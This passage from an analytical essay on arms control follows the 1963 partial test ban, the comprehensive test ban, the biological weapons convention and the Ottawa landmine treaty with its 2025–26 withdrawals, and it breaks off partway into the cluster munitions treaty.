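Khrushchev, however, wrote to President Kennedy in December believing that Dean had offered to accept two to four inspections, and he proposed two or three. Kennedy (1963) replied in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* that Dean had mentioned only eight to ten. He added that he had hoped for a matching Soviet move. Khrushchev answered that inspections were unnecessary and that he had accepted a few only to reach an agreement. American and Soviet envoys met ten times in January 1963 and exchanged lists of seismic stations, but the Soviet side ended the talks on January 31, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meetings.

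By then Kennedy was willing to consider six inspections or even five, so the two sides were perhaps only two apart. But a little more patience would not necessarily have produced a comprehensive ban. Dean argued that a quota of three amounted to a quota of one, because a government would never dare use its last inspection and would face an argument over each of the others. The Soviet offer also appeared to cover only visits by invitation, whereas the Americans wanted an obligation to admit inspectors. And Khrushchev had a reason for refusing that he could not give at the time. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

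The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior American military officers, were also an obstacle because they wanted to keep testing in every environment. Burr and Montford judge that the Chiefs' testimony against a treaty would have doomed it in the Senate. The Acronym Institute (2007) describes a recording of a White House meeting on 9 July 1963 in which Kennedy was still discussing their opposition. Probably no number of inspections would have been acceptable to both Khrushchev and two-thirds of the Senate.

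### Ten days in Moscow

When Kennedy announced on 10 June 1963 that the three powers would hold talks in Moscow, the stated aim was still a comprehensive ban, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, August 21*. Khrushchev met the American and British envoys, Averell Harriman and Lord Hailsham, on 15 July and withdrew his offer of two or three inspections. According to Harriman's report, quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting, the envoys saw no point in arguing and stated for the record that their governments preferred a comprehensive ban but would accept a ban covering only three environments, without inspection, "as a first step towards the comprehensive agreement".

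The negotiators initialled the text ten days later, and ministers signed it on 5 August. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September, and it entered into force on 10 October.

The Moscow talks excluded a full test ban, but only after nearly five years of bargaining in which each side had learned what the other would refuse. Excluding it also removed the verification problem, because each power could detect atmospheric explosions from outside the other's territory and the partial ban therefore needed no inspectors. Governments that exclude an option at the outset have not had those years of bargaining, and their treaty may not be as easy to verify.

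Leaving out underground tests made a deal possible in 1963, but it does not fully explain how quickly the deal was reached. The United States had proposed a similar partial ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and Khrushchev had rejected it out of hand until late spring 1963. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both governments, and Harriman came to believe that Khrushchev wanted a popular treaty that China would refuse to sign, because its refusal would isolate Beijing within the communist movement.

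### Testing moved underground

The three signatories stopped testing in the atmosphere but continued underground. The totals below are sums of the yearly counts in *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 1945–2006*, a table from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

| Tests by the US, the USSR and Britain | To the end of 1963 | From 1964 |
|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric or underwater | 457 | 0 |
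| Underground | 136 | 1,199 |
| Total | 593 | 1,199 |

They averaged about 31 tests a year from 1945 to 1963 and about 41 a year from 1964 to 1992, when the United States conducted its last test. The United States had begun moving its tests underground before the treaty, and 57 of its 96 tests in 1962 were below the surface. The change was sharper in the Soviet Union, which conducted only two underground tests before the treaty and 494 after it. France and China never signed and carried out another 69 atmospheric tests between them, the last in 1980.

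The partial test ban still brought a large health benefit. The UN's scientific committee on radiation estimates in *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation* that all atmospheric tests had a combined yield of 440 megatons, with the highest yearly totals in 1961 and 1962. The average person's yearly dose from global fallout has fallen from about 130 microsieverts in 1963 to about 10. Radioactive decay accounts for some of that decline, but the dose could not have fallen so far if the superpowers had kept testing at their 1962 rate of 117 atmospheric explosions a year.

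Under the informal moratorium that preceded the treaty, the three powers conducted no tests of any kind from November 1958 to September 1961, although there were no inspectors and no signed agreement. Then the Soviet Union resumed testing, the United States followed two weeks later, and by the end of 1962 they had conducted more than 200 tests. The partial treaty restrained the three powers less than the moratorium had, but they have kept to its ban on atmospheric tests for over sixty years.

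### The comprehensive ban, 1996 to 2026

In the preamble to the 1963 treaty, the parties declared that they sought to end all nuclear test explosions "for all time" and would continue negotiating. Progress over the next three decades was modest. A 1974 treaty capped the yield of American and Soviet underground tests at 150 kilotons. The three original parties tried and failed to negotiate a comprehensive ban in the late 1970s. In 1991 a group of non-nuclear states used the amendment clause of the 1963 treaty to call a conference on extending the ban underground, but each of the three original parties could veto amendments, and the conference produced none.

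Serious negotiations began only after the Cold War. The Soviet Union had stopped testing in 1990 and the United States in 1992, and the Conference on Disarmament took up a comprehensive test ban treaty in 1994. India then used the consensus rule to block the finished text, objecting among other things that the nuclear powers would not commit to a timetable for disarmament. According to IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), the negotiations ended without unanimity on 9 August 1996, and the UN General Assembly adopted the treaty by a vote on 10 September.

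Moving to the Assembly avoided the consensus rule, but the treaty still enters into force only when 44 named states have ratified it, so any one of them can delay it indefinitely. Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* counted 188 signatures and 179 ratifications in September 2026. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. The US Senate voted the treaty down in 1999.

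States have mostly behaved as if the ban were in force. Only North Korea has tested a nuclear device this century, most recently in 2017. In October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered tests "on an equal basis" with other countries, but his energy secretary quickly denied any plan for nuclear explosions, and eleven months later the United States had conducted none. Lederer reports in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) that Russia also threatened to resume testing, and that both Russia and China deny Trump's accusation of secret testing. In August 2026 the European Union asked the remaining states to ratify "without any preconditions or further delay", according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026).

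The argument about hidden tests has also returned. In 1958 the physicist Edward Teller, a leading opponent of a test ban, argued that a country could conceal an underground explosion by muffling its seismic signal. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment meant to help detect such tests, which China is alleged to be conducting. Detection has improved enormously since 1958, and the explosions still in dispute are very small.

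### Whether the partial ban helped or delayed the full one

The negotiators' statements give only weak support to the view that the partial ban was a stepping stone to a full one. Harriman and Hailsham called it a "first step" on the record with Khrushchev, and the treaty's preamble committed all the parties to go further. But a government that has just given up its main aim has good reason to call the result a first step, whatever it does next.

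The governments' later actions better fit the view that the partial ban weakened public pressure for a full one. To win the Joint Chiefs' support for ratification, the White House accepted their conditions, which committed it to continuing the underground tests that the treaty still allowed. These tests sometimes vented radioactive material into the air. According to Beyond Nuclear's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty 50 Years Later*, a State Department document shows that the superpowers had a tacit "gentleman's agreement" not to publicise these leaks, partly to avoid public criticism of testing. Officials evidently thought that news of fallout could still mobilise people against tests. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty helped the superpowers develop their arsenals by making underground tests routine.

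If inspections had been the only obstacle in 1963, governments should have returned to a comprehensive ban as seismology improved. They did not sign one until 1996, after the Cold War had ended and the main testing powers had already stopped testing. The delay suggests either that the pressure for a ban had gone or that verification had never been the only problem. Khrushchev's memoirs and the Chiefs' position both point to the second explanation.

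None of this makes the 1963 deal a mistake. A comprehensive treaty was not available that July, and refusing the partial one would probably have meant more atmospheric tests and more fallout. If the deal did harm, it did so later, by easing public worry about strontium in milk. Had that worry lasted, a campaign might have forced a full ban in the 1970s. Nobody can know whether that campaign would have happened, and governments might well have resisted it.

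### Biological weapons without chemical ones

Biological weapons provide a clearer test of whether a partial ban weakens the pressure for a full one, because states predicted this before the deal and we can check their prediction. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but let states make and keep them. In 1968, when the disarmament conference in Geneva was considering how to close that gap, Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons first. It submitted a draft convention the following year.

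The British case rested on practical differences between chemical and biological weapons. Armies had used chemical weapons on a large scale, and several states kept stocks to deter an attack, so those states were unlikely to give them up without inspections. Biological weapons were largely untried and hard to control, and commanders had little use for them. The United States, which was using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam and did not want to negotiate about them, supported the proposal. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons unilaterally.

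The Soviet Union, its allies and a number of non-aligned countries objected. They argued that the Protocol had treated the two kinds of weapon together, and that a separate treaty would weaken the case for a chemical ban and might even encourage a chemical arms race. In March 1971, the Soviet Union reversed its position and submitted a draft that covered only biological weapons. By August the superpowers had agreed on a common text. The convention opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in 1975. To meet the earlier objection, the negotiators included an article that commits the parties to continue negotiating in good faith on chemical weapons but sets no deadline.

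The negotiators left out verification too. The original British draft would have had the UN investigate alleged use of biological weapons. Under the final text, a state that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation. Western governments accepted this because they thought the weapons had little military value and doubted that inspectors could police laboratories. The convention also required little change from the United States, which had already renounced the weapons, but a great deal from the Soviet Union, whose compliance nobody could check.

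Soviet leaders signed the convention and then expanded their programme. In the early 1970s they set up Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes that did weapons research, and the wider programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat until 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military was responsible. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who emigrated to the United States that year, later said that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon's renunciation. If so, the lack of inspections in America may also have helped sustain the Soviet programme.

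It would be unfair to blame the Soviet violation on the decision to separate biological from chemical weapons, because the Soviet programme broke the part of the ban that states had retained. A joint treaty in 1971 would have met the same Soviet refusal to admit inspectors that had defeated the comprehensive test ban. More likely, there would have been no treaty on either weapon for some time. The world would then not have been falsely reassured, but other governments would have lacked a rule that most of them seem to have followed.

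The Soviet prediction about chemical weapons was half right. The ban did come, but it took another 21 years, during which Iraq used chemical weapons extensively against Iran and against its own Kurdish population, and the United States resumed production in 1987 after a break of nearly two decades. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 prohibits the whole category and lets an international organisation inspect factories and stockpiles. In 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the stocks declared under it.

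Supporters of a chemical ban could cite the commitment to keep negotiating throughout those years, which supports the view that the partial treaty was a stepping stone. Other events seem to have mattered more. Iraq's attacks showed the harm chemical weapons could do, and in 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev's government accepted the principle of mandatory inspections on Soviet territory, which its predecessors had refused for decades. The chemical convention opened for signature about 20 years after the biological one, and the comprehensive test ban 33 years after the partial one, but both opened within five years of the Soviet Union's collapse. A common political cause explains that timing better than either partial treaty does.

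Pressure to verify the biological ban itself does appear to have faded. Negotiators spent the second half of the 1990s on a protocol that would have added declarations and site visits, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets. Fifty years after states signed the convention, it still had no inspectors. Chemical weapons, which states had set aside in 1971 as too difficult, therefore ended up under the stronger treaty.

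## Making a total ban the condition of entry: the landmine treaty

In the talks on nuclear tests and biological weapons, states gave up a full ban to get a partial one. The governments that negotiated the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines ruled out partial bans and accepted that the United States, Russia and China might stay outside. They did so because a consensus negotiation had just produced rules that many of them thought far too weak.

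### Regulating mines by consensus

An anti-personnel mine explodes when a person steps on it or comes close, and it can stay live for decades after a war. The CCW had regulated mines since 1980 through its Protocol II, which its parties met to strengthen in 1995 and 1996. Velin (1997), in *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process*, recalls that the first of these meetings, in Vienna, dealt mainly with how armies use mines and with technical specifications. China, Russia and India were key participants there.

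The parties agreed on Amended Protocol II in May 1996. It extended the rules to civil wars and was meant to phase out most use of "dumb" mines, which cannot destroy or deactivate themselves. It placed almost no new limits on "smart" mines, which can. The US Department of War (2025) still lists the protocol's main duties as binding on American forces. Mines scattered from a distance must self-destruct, have a back-up that deactivates them, and be detectable with ordinary equipment. Armies must also record where they lay mines and deal with them once the fighting ends.

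Campaigners had wanted a ban. In a policy brief from the Institute for Policy Studies, the coordinator of the US campaign against mines argues that the consensus rule let opponents such as India and China weaken the protocol until it had almost no effect. That is too harsh, since the protocol still governs American mines, but governments were slow to adopt it. By September 1997 only 10 states had ratified it, half the number it needed to enter into force.

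Wurst's *Closing In On a Landmine Ban* reports that only four states supported language calling for a comprehensive ban during the CCW review. Thirteen months after the review ended, 97 governments signed a declaration in favour of one. Many had changed their policies by then, but the count of four probably also understated support for a ban. A government gains little by backing a proposal that others are certain to block, so positions taken in a consensus body are a poor guide to what states would accept elsewhere.

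### The Ottawa process

In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged governments meeting in Ottawa to return in December 1997 and sign a ban. He later described this as a risk, since the governments had 14 months to write a treaty and no draft to work from.

Austria drafted the text and circulated three versions in about six months. Officials discussed them in Vienna in February 1997 and in Bonn in April, and campaigners contributed a draft of their own. The Austrian text made a small but important change to the CCW's definition, which covered mines "primarily" designed for a person to set off. It dropped "primarily", a word that gave governments room to argue that a mine had some other main purpose. Before it joined the process, Britain had reclassified one of its models as "a runway denial mine". The Austrian text also prohibited reservations.

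In June, 97 states meeting in Brussels signed a declaration that set the entry condition. It listed the treaty's "essential elements" as a comprehensive ban on using, stockpiling, producing and transferring anti-personnel mines, the destruction of existing ones, and help with clearance. Governments that endorsed these elements could negotiate the final text in Oslo in September, and the rest could only observe. The signatories included 13 of NATO's 16 members and most of the countries with severe mine problems. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and both Koreas did not sign in Brussels.

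A government could meet the entry condition by endorsing a ban in principle and then ask for exceptions, so the organisers also relied on a voting rule. Any change to the Austrian draft needed the support of two-thirds of the delegations. A state that wanted to weaken the ban had to persuade about 60 of the 90 full participants, whereas a single objection could keep a prohibition out of a CCW text. The possibility of a vote was enough to protect the draft, and the conference never held one. Instead, its chairman, the South African ambassador Jacob Selebi, and his colleagues judged where the majority lay.

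The United States preferred a rival forum, the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, because Russia and China belonged to it. Ralph Earle of the US arms control agency told the conference in July 1997 that states outside the Brussels Declaration accounted for at least half of the world's past mine activity. Earle said an agreement that included those states would take longer but would cover the main producers and exporters. Russia's ambassador to the United Nations, Sergey Lavrov, had argued the previous autumn that a treaty without those producers would be "senseless".

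This was a serious argument, but the Geneva conference, which also worked by consensus, could not act on it because some members refused to discuss mines unless the conference also took up nuclear disarmament. When it appointed a coordinator in June to explore whether it might negotiate on mines, the Syrian delegate had to leave the room so that nobody would object. The deadlock suited the Ottawa group. Velin reports, citing sources close to Canada, that Ottawa did not want the conference to take up mines until the ban treaty was complete. If serious talks had begun in Geneva, hesitant governments would have had a respectable reason to wait for their outcome.

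### The American demands at Oslo

The United States announced on 18 August 1997 that it would take part in the Oslo conference, which opened two weeks later. It had briefed some 40 governments on the changes it wanted, and the State Department called the tone of those meetings generally positive, according to Leklem, in *U.S. To Join 'Ottawa Process'; Will Seek Changes to Treaty*. According to the Institute for Policy Studies brief, Washington made five demands and insisted on all of them as conditions for signing.

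| Demand | What it would have allowed |
|---|---|
| An exception for Korea | Keeping and using anti-personnel mines on the Korean Peninsula |
| An exemption for mixed systems | Keeping weapons that scatter anti-tank and anti-personnel mines together |
| A delay of nine years | Postponing obligations while the Pentagon looked for alternatives |
| A right to withdraw if attacked | Leaving the treaty when a war began |
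| Reservations | Signing without accepting every provision |

As an alternative to the nine-year delay, the United States proposed that the treaty enter into force only after a majority of mine producers and users had ratified it. That would have let the states least interested in a ban hold up the treaty, as the requirement that 44 listed states ratify has done with the comprehensive test ban.

In *Clinton Spurns Global Ban On Land Mines*, Cloud calculated that the nine-year delay could have postponed full compliance for as long as 19 years, because the draft already allowed a ten-year phase-out. In the final treaty, the ten-year period applies only to clearing mines already in the ground, so the delay for the bans on use and production would have been nine years.

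Accounts differed on how far the Americans moved. President Clinton said that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had changed their position three times to help reach a deal. Close observers told Velin that the position had not really changed in a year and a half. Both could be right, since the United States seems to have offered different combinations of demands that would have had much the same effect. Near the end, Canada's prime minister, Jean Chrétien, called Clinton to discuss dropping every American demand except a long deferral. Campaigners and the strictest governments denounced the idea.

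The United States withdrew on 17 September rather than force a vote it expected to lose. In *Remarks on International Efforts To Eliminate Landmines and an Exchange With Reporters*, Clinton (1997) said "there is a line that I simply cannot cross", referring to the safety of American troops. He pointed to the 37,000 stationed in South Korea, who faced a North Korean army of a million with Seoul only 27 miles away.

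This was clearly a red line, but Clinton announced it after the bargaining was over, so it could no longer influence the text. It served mainly to explain the US refusal to sign. The other delegations adopted the treaty the next day.

### What "near" would have done

The most technical American proposal concerned anti-handling devices, which are booby traps that protect an anti-tank mine by exploding when someone tries to lift or disarm it. The draft banned mines that a person's presence, proximity or contact would set off, but exempted anti-tank mines, including those with anti-handling devices. Wurst notes that many governments in the process would have dropped out if the treaty had covered anti-tank mines.

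American forces protected their anti-tank mines differently. One weapon scattered anti-tank and anti-personnel mines together, so that soldiers clearing a path for their tanks on foot would set off the anti-personnel mines. The draft treaty banned these anti-personnel mines because they were separate munitions. The United States proposed redefining "anti-handling device" to include an anti-personnel mine "near" an anti-tank mine. The treaty would still have banned all anti-personnel mines, but the ones in the American weapon would have been classified as anti-handling devices instead.

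Delegates asked what "near" meant. Any distance would have been arbitrary, and a state could have made a whole field of anti-personnel mines legal by dropping a few anti-tank mines among them. One negotiator compared the proposal to "painting the word 'dog' on the side of a cow". The exemption had been tolerable because an anti-handling device is supposed to explode when someone deliberately interferes with the mine, whereas a scattered anti-personnel mine explodes when anyone walks past. The change would have removed that safeguard.

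Clinton reasonably objected, however, that the treaty allowed other countries' anti-tank systems while banning the American one, even though the American mines destroyed themselves. He said that in thousands of tests, only one mine had self-destructed late, by an hour. Some campaigners also disliked the exemption for anti-tank mines with anti-handling devices. Stephen Goose of the US campaign thought these mines endangered civilians in much the same way as anti-personnel mines. Nearly three years after Oslo, the parties still had not clarified which devices were too sensitive to be legal.

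The United States wanted to distinguish mines that stay dangerous from those that do not, as Amended Protocol II does. The Ottawa group wanted to ban every mine that a person sets off, however briefly it stays live, because that rule left governments less to argue about.

### Who would have conceded, and who would not

Among Washington's allies, Australia, Germany and Spain supported some of its demands, and Japan also wanted states to be able to defer their obligations. Venezuela hoped to keep a right to use mines when its security was seriously threatened.

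Most delegations wanted an early ban without exceptions, and the African group was the largest organised part of that majority. It included Angola and Mozambique, two of the worst-affected countries in the world. Velin's list of full participants names 26 African states out of about 90. If they all opposed an amendment, its sponsors would have needed 60 of the remaining 64 votes, and governments such as Austria, Mexico and Norway were not going to vote for it. The African states' numbers therefore protected the strong text under the Oslo rules, whereas in a consensus body, where every state has a veto, they could only have blocked an agreement.

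Delegates also doubted that concessions would bring in anyone else. They said privately that Russia and China would not sign any clear ban in the foreseeable future, and that even a text weak enough for the Americans would not attract them. The two countries could deal with mines in other forums. Russia partly supported this judgment in its closing statement, when it called the treaty an obstacle to a global ban and complained that it ignored the "legitimate interests" of absent states. One senior diplomat disagreed and told Velin that details of the definition and verification rules had "cut the line" to Russia, China and India. But none of those governments had indicated what text they would sign.

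Amended Protocol II, a weaker agreement that already existed, made it easier for the Ottawa group to insist on a total ban. Ordinarily, excluding weaker options from a negotiation means that reluctant states may end up with no obligations at all. In this case, the major powers could still accept the protocol's limited restrictions, and Russia, China, India, Pakistan and the United States all later joined it.

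### What the treaty requires, and what followed

The treaty prohibits the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines "under any circumstances". Each party has four years to destroy its stockpile and ten to clear its mined land, though it can ask for more time. States may keep a small number of mines for training. At Oslo, several governments understood this to mean a couple of thousand each, but Bangladesh and Finland each held more than 12,000 by 2025.

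The treaty's verification rules are light. Germany wanted real inspections and Mexico wanted none, so the compromise combines annual self-reporting with fact-finding missions that a majority of parties can authorise. A party can also demand an explanation from another through the UN Secretary-General. Thailand did this in July 2025, after mines injured its soldiers on the Cambodian border. Cambodia denied laying them and replied in October. ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), the annual report of the international campaign against landmines, quotes a British expert who thought the mines had been in the ground no more than a few months.

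In December 1997, 122 countries signed the treaty, and it entered into force in March 1999. It now has 162 parties, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026). Votes for the UN General Assembly's annual resolution in favour of the treaty rose from 142 in 1997 to 173 in 2024, when Russia alone voted against it and 14 states abstained.

The treaty's clearest achievement is the destruction of stockpiles. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) reports that 94 parties have destroyed over 55 million mines. Greece and Ukraine still have stockpiles, long after their respective deadlines of 2008 and 2010. Some governments would have scrapped old mines anyway, and the United States destroyed 1.5 million without joining. Even so, destroying a stockpile is hard to reverse, and disarmament on this scale is rare under treaties without inspectors.

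Clearance has been slower. MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) records that teams cleared 163 square kilometres and destroyed 115,000 anti-personnel mines in 2025, but at least 65 states and other areas still have known or suspected mine contamination.

In the mid-1990s the US State Department estimated that mines killed or maimed more than 26,000 people a year. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports 6,929 recorded casualties in 2025. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first is an estimate, while the second covers only recorded cases and includes victims of other unexploded ordnance. Casualties have probably fallen, but by less than the difference between the two figures, and the end of several wars must account for part of the fall.

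Casualties have recently begun to rise, and the 2025 total was 10% higher than the year before and the highest since 2020. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) reports at least 1,955 deaths. Myanmar and Syria, neither of which has joined the treaty, accounted for half of the casualties. Improvised mines cause more casualties than manufactured ones, and many of the people who make and lay improvised mines belong to armed groups that cannot join a treaty. But casualties from manufactured anti-personnel mines tripled between 2020 and 2024, to 1,540.

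The campaign still lists twelve states as producers, all of them outside the treaty. Only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appear to be actively making or developing mines, but the others, including China, have not promised to stop permanently. Government forces in Russia, Myanmar, Iran and North Korea have laid new mines in the past two years, and Russia has used at least 13 types in Ukraine.

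Russia's conduct also counts against the alternative the Ottawa group rejected, a weaker agreement that included the major powers. Russia is a party to one such agreement, Amended Protocol II, which the major powers helped to write, yet its forces have contaminated large parts of Ukraine with mines during the war there.

### American policy outside the treaty

For years the United States acted almost like a party to the treaty. It had suspended exports of anti-personnel mines in 1992, and on the day it left the Oslo talks Clinton promised to stop using them everywhere except Korea by 2003 and to have alternatives ready for Korea by 2006. In 1998 the administration pledged to sign the treaty by 2006 if the Pentagon found suitable alternatives, but the United States did not sign in 2006. The Institute for Policy Studies brief pointed out that this condition let the Pentagon keep its mines for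 as long as it failed to find a substitute.

Since then, American policy has changed with each administration. President Obama announced in 2014 that the United States would not produce or acquire any more anti-personnel mines and would not use them outside Korea, according to the Stimson Center. In January 2020 the Trump White House cancelled that policy, arguing that it could put American troops at a severe disadvantage. President Biden restored similar limits in 2022 but sent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in late 2024, contrary to both his own policy and the export moratorium.

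In December 2025 the Department of War withdrew Biden's policy. The department's interim rules set no geographic limits, let regional commanders approve the use of mines, and end the destruction of stocks that still work. They keep the ban on mines that do not deactivate themselves and require all mines to self-destruct within 30 days.

Several of the surviving restrictions match those in Amended Protocol II, which legally binds the United States. The restrictions that were dropped were voluntary, so the treaty's influence on the United States was easy to reverse. A president can abandon a voluntary policy with a memorandum, whereas a party to the mine ban has to give six months' notice and explain its reasons to the other parties and the UN Security Council.

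### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

The treaty lost members for the first time when five European states left.

| State | Role at Oslo in 1997 | Notice given | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | Observers | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | Observer | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Full participant | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

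All five border Russia or its ally Belarus. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states said that military threats had increased significantly and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland's prime minister said there was no immediate threat but that the country had to prepare for changes in its security. Finland, Lithuania and Poland have indicated they will produce mines again.

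The military case for leaving the treaty was not clear even to the countries' own armed forces. Latvia's commander said in January 2024 that more effective weapons were available and that guarding minefields around the clock would tie up soldiers. Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that the country could defend itself without leaving the treaty. Finland's defence forces had said in 2022 that they did not consider the mines a critical capability. ICBL-CMC cites these statements as evidence that the withdrawals were unnecessary. The withdrawals may have been unnecessary, but generals have to plan within existing law, and governments may also have wanted to send Russia a signal.

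Four of the five countries now leaving had only observed the Oslo conference, as had Ukraine. Finland's delegation rejected the treaty for the time being and asked for a much longer deadline to destroy stockpiles. These countries joined later, when Europe seemed safer and the ban had become the normal position for a European government, although their geography had not changed and Russia was still outside the treaty. The entry condition had initially separated the committed states from the doubtful ones, which included most of those now leaving.

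Ukraine's position is harder because it is already at war, and the treaty does not let a party withdraw during an armed conflict. In July 2025 Ukraine therefore told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty's operation until the war ended. It relied on a rule in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties that can excuse a state after a fundamental change of circumstances. Ukraine argued that it had accepted the ban on the basis of security assurances from Russia, Britain and the United States under the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, and that the Russian invasion had destroyed that basis.

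ICBL-CMC replies that the treaty has no provision for suspension, allows no reservations and applies in every war, whoever started it. The treaty was drafted with war in mind. ICBL-CMC also claims that Article 73 of the Vienna Convention rules out the change-of-circumstances argument during armed conflict. That goes too far, because the article provides only that the convention does not prejudge questions arising from the outbreak of hostilities. The argument from the landmine treaty's own text is much stronger. If a party could suspend the ban when attacked, it would gain by declaration the right that the United States sought at Oslo and did not get.

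The legal answer does not address Ukraine's practical complaint. The treaty binds Ukraine but not Russia, which has used mines on a huge scale in its invasion. There are signs that Ukraine has used them too, though the extent is unclear. The other parties have not agreed on how to deal with this, and ICBL-CMC calls their public reaction to the treaty's recent troubles "relatively muted".

The withdrawal rule also gives a government that fears an invasion a reason to leave while it is still at peace, because once war has begun it is too late. Finland and the Baltic states did so. If the treaty had let parties leave when attacked, some of these states might have stayed longer, but the ban would then have depended on peace. The treaty also allows no reservations, so they could not ask for a limited exception, such as mines along one border, and had to leave entirely to keep any mines.

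### Would an exception for Korea have brought in the United States?

An exception for Korea alone would probably not have been enough for the United States to join the treaty in 1997. Clinton required a transition period and protection for the anti-tank systems, and said he "could never agree" to leave troops without the anti-tank weapons he considered most effective. Those systems were meant for use anywhere, from Seoul to the Iraq-Kuwait border. The United States would therefore also have needed either the redefinition of anti-handling devices or a deferral long enough to replace them.

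Even the nine-year deferral might only have postponed the American refusal. It would have expired at about the time Clinton had set for ending the use of mines in Korea, and the Pentagon was not ready to give them up by then. A binding deadline might have made the Pentagon work harder on alternatives, but the treaty would also have needed 67 votes in the Senate. In 1997 a bill by Senators Patrick Leahy and Chuck Hagel to end new American deployments of mines had 59 sponsors, including the two of them.

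The best argument for granting the United States an exception for Korea is that it might have made American limits on mines harder to undo. The exception would have gained little in the short term, since the United States had already stopped exporting mines and was destroying most of its stockpile. Obama and Biden both later adopted policies that banned the use of anti-personnel mines everywhere except Korea, which is roughly what a treaty with the exception would have required. Had the United States ratified such a treaty, Trump would have had to withdraw from it formally in 2020 to lift the restrictions, and Biden could not have lawfully sent mines to Ukraine.

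The damage to the ban would have depended on which concession the other states made. An exception limited to one heavily guarded strip of land, with no villages in it, would have left most of the treaty's humanitarian benefit intact, but other states might have demanded the same. Campaigners warned at the time that it would set a precedent for other hostile amendments, and Turkey and Kuwait both complained at Oslo that the text did not account for their security needs. Finland and the Baltic states could have made a similar case for the Russian border. The redefinition would have done more damage, because any country with anti-tank mines could have relied on it anywhere.

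Nor was American membership essential to the treaty's main purpose. How much a treaty among willing states must cover to match a weaker universal one depends on what is counted. Many of the countries with the most mines in the ground and the most people injured by them were already at Oslo, but the arsenals of the major military powers were mostly outside the treaty and have stayed there. The sponsors chose to count the mines in the ground and the injuries, and later treaties on other weapons followed their method. The governments on Russia's border have now judged the treaty by the arsenals instead.

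## The same method applied to cluster munitions and nuclear weapons

The sponsors of the landmine treaty decided on a ban and went ahead without the states that objected. Governments used the same approach to ban cluster munitions in 2008 and nuclear weapons in 2017. The cluster munitions treaty allowed exceptions of a kind the landmine negotiators had refused, and several countries with large arsenals joined. No nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear treaty, which has no comparable exceptions.

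### The road to Dublin

A cluster munition is a bomb, rocket or shell that opens in the air and scatters small explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area. Many fail to explode on landing and later kill people, as landmines do. Israel's 2006 war in Lebanon left perhaps a million unexploded submunitions there, according to the Arms Control Association's *107 Countries Approve Cluster Munitions Treaty*. That November the parties to the CCW agreed only to hold more expert discussions, and Norway announced a conference of its own.

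The conference met in Oslo in February 2007 without the United States, Russia, China or Israel. The Jerusalem Post's *46 nations declare cluster bomb ban* reported that 46 of the 49 governments present adopted a declaration, and that Poland, Romania and Japan did not. The Oslo Conference on Cluster Munitions' *Declaration* (2007) committed the 46 to conclude a treaty by 2008 prohibiting cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". This goal was looser than the total ban that governments had to endorse before they could negotiate on landmines. Britain, France and Germany could adopt it and still believe that their own weapons were acceptable.

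The formal entry condition came a year later, with the Wellington Declaration of February 2008. Borrie (2008), in *How the Cluster Munition Ban Was Won*, treats the declaration as the step that took states into the final negotiations in Dublin. By the end of the Dublin conference's first week in May, 119 countries supported the declaration.

Between the two declarations, the sponsors made a drafting change that mattered more than either. The text they circulated for a December 2007 meeting in Vienna dropped the phrase about unacceptable harm. It banned all cluster munitions and left a blank space for exceptions, so a government that wanted to keep a weapon had to persuade the others to allow an exception. Some US allies proposed exempting self-destructing submunitions. Norwegian and British experts responded with test data and a survey of southern Lebanon, where Israel had used the M85, a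 submunition that has self-destructing versions. Their report strongly impressed delegates, and support for the exemption faded.

### What the sponsors conceded

By the Dublin conference, the participants had split into two camps. A group made up mostly of US allies wanted exceptions, a transition period and protection for joint operations with American forces. A larger group of mainly developing countries, nicknamed the "teetotallers" by the organisers, wanted no exceptions.

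The definition gave the allies a narrow exception. Under the treaty, printed in the UK government's *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2010), a weapon escapes the ban only if it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions and each of them:

- weighs more than four kilograms;
- can detect and engage a single target;
- has an electronic mechanism to destroy itself;
- has an electronic feature that deactivates it if that fails.

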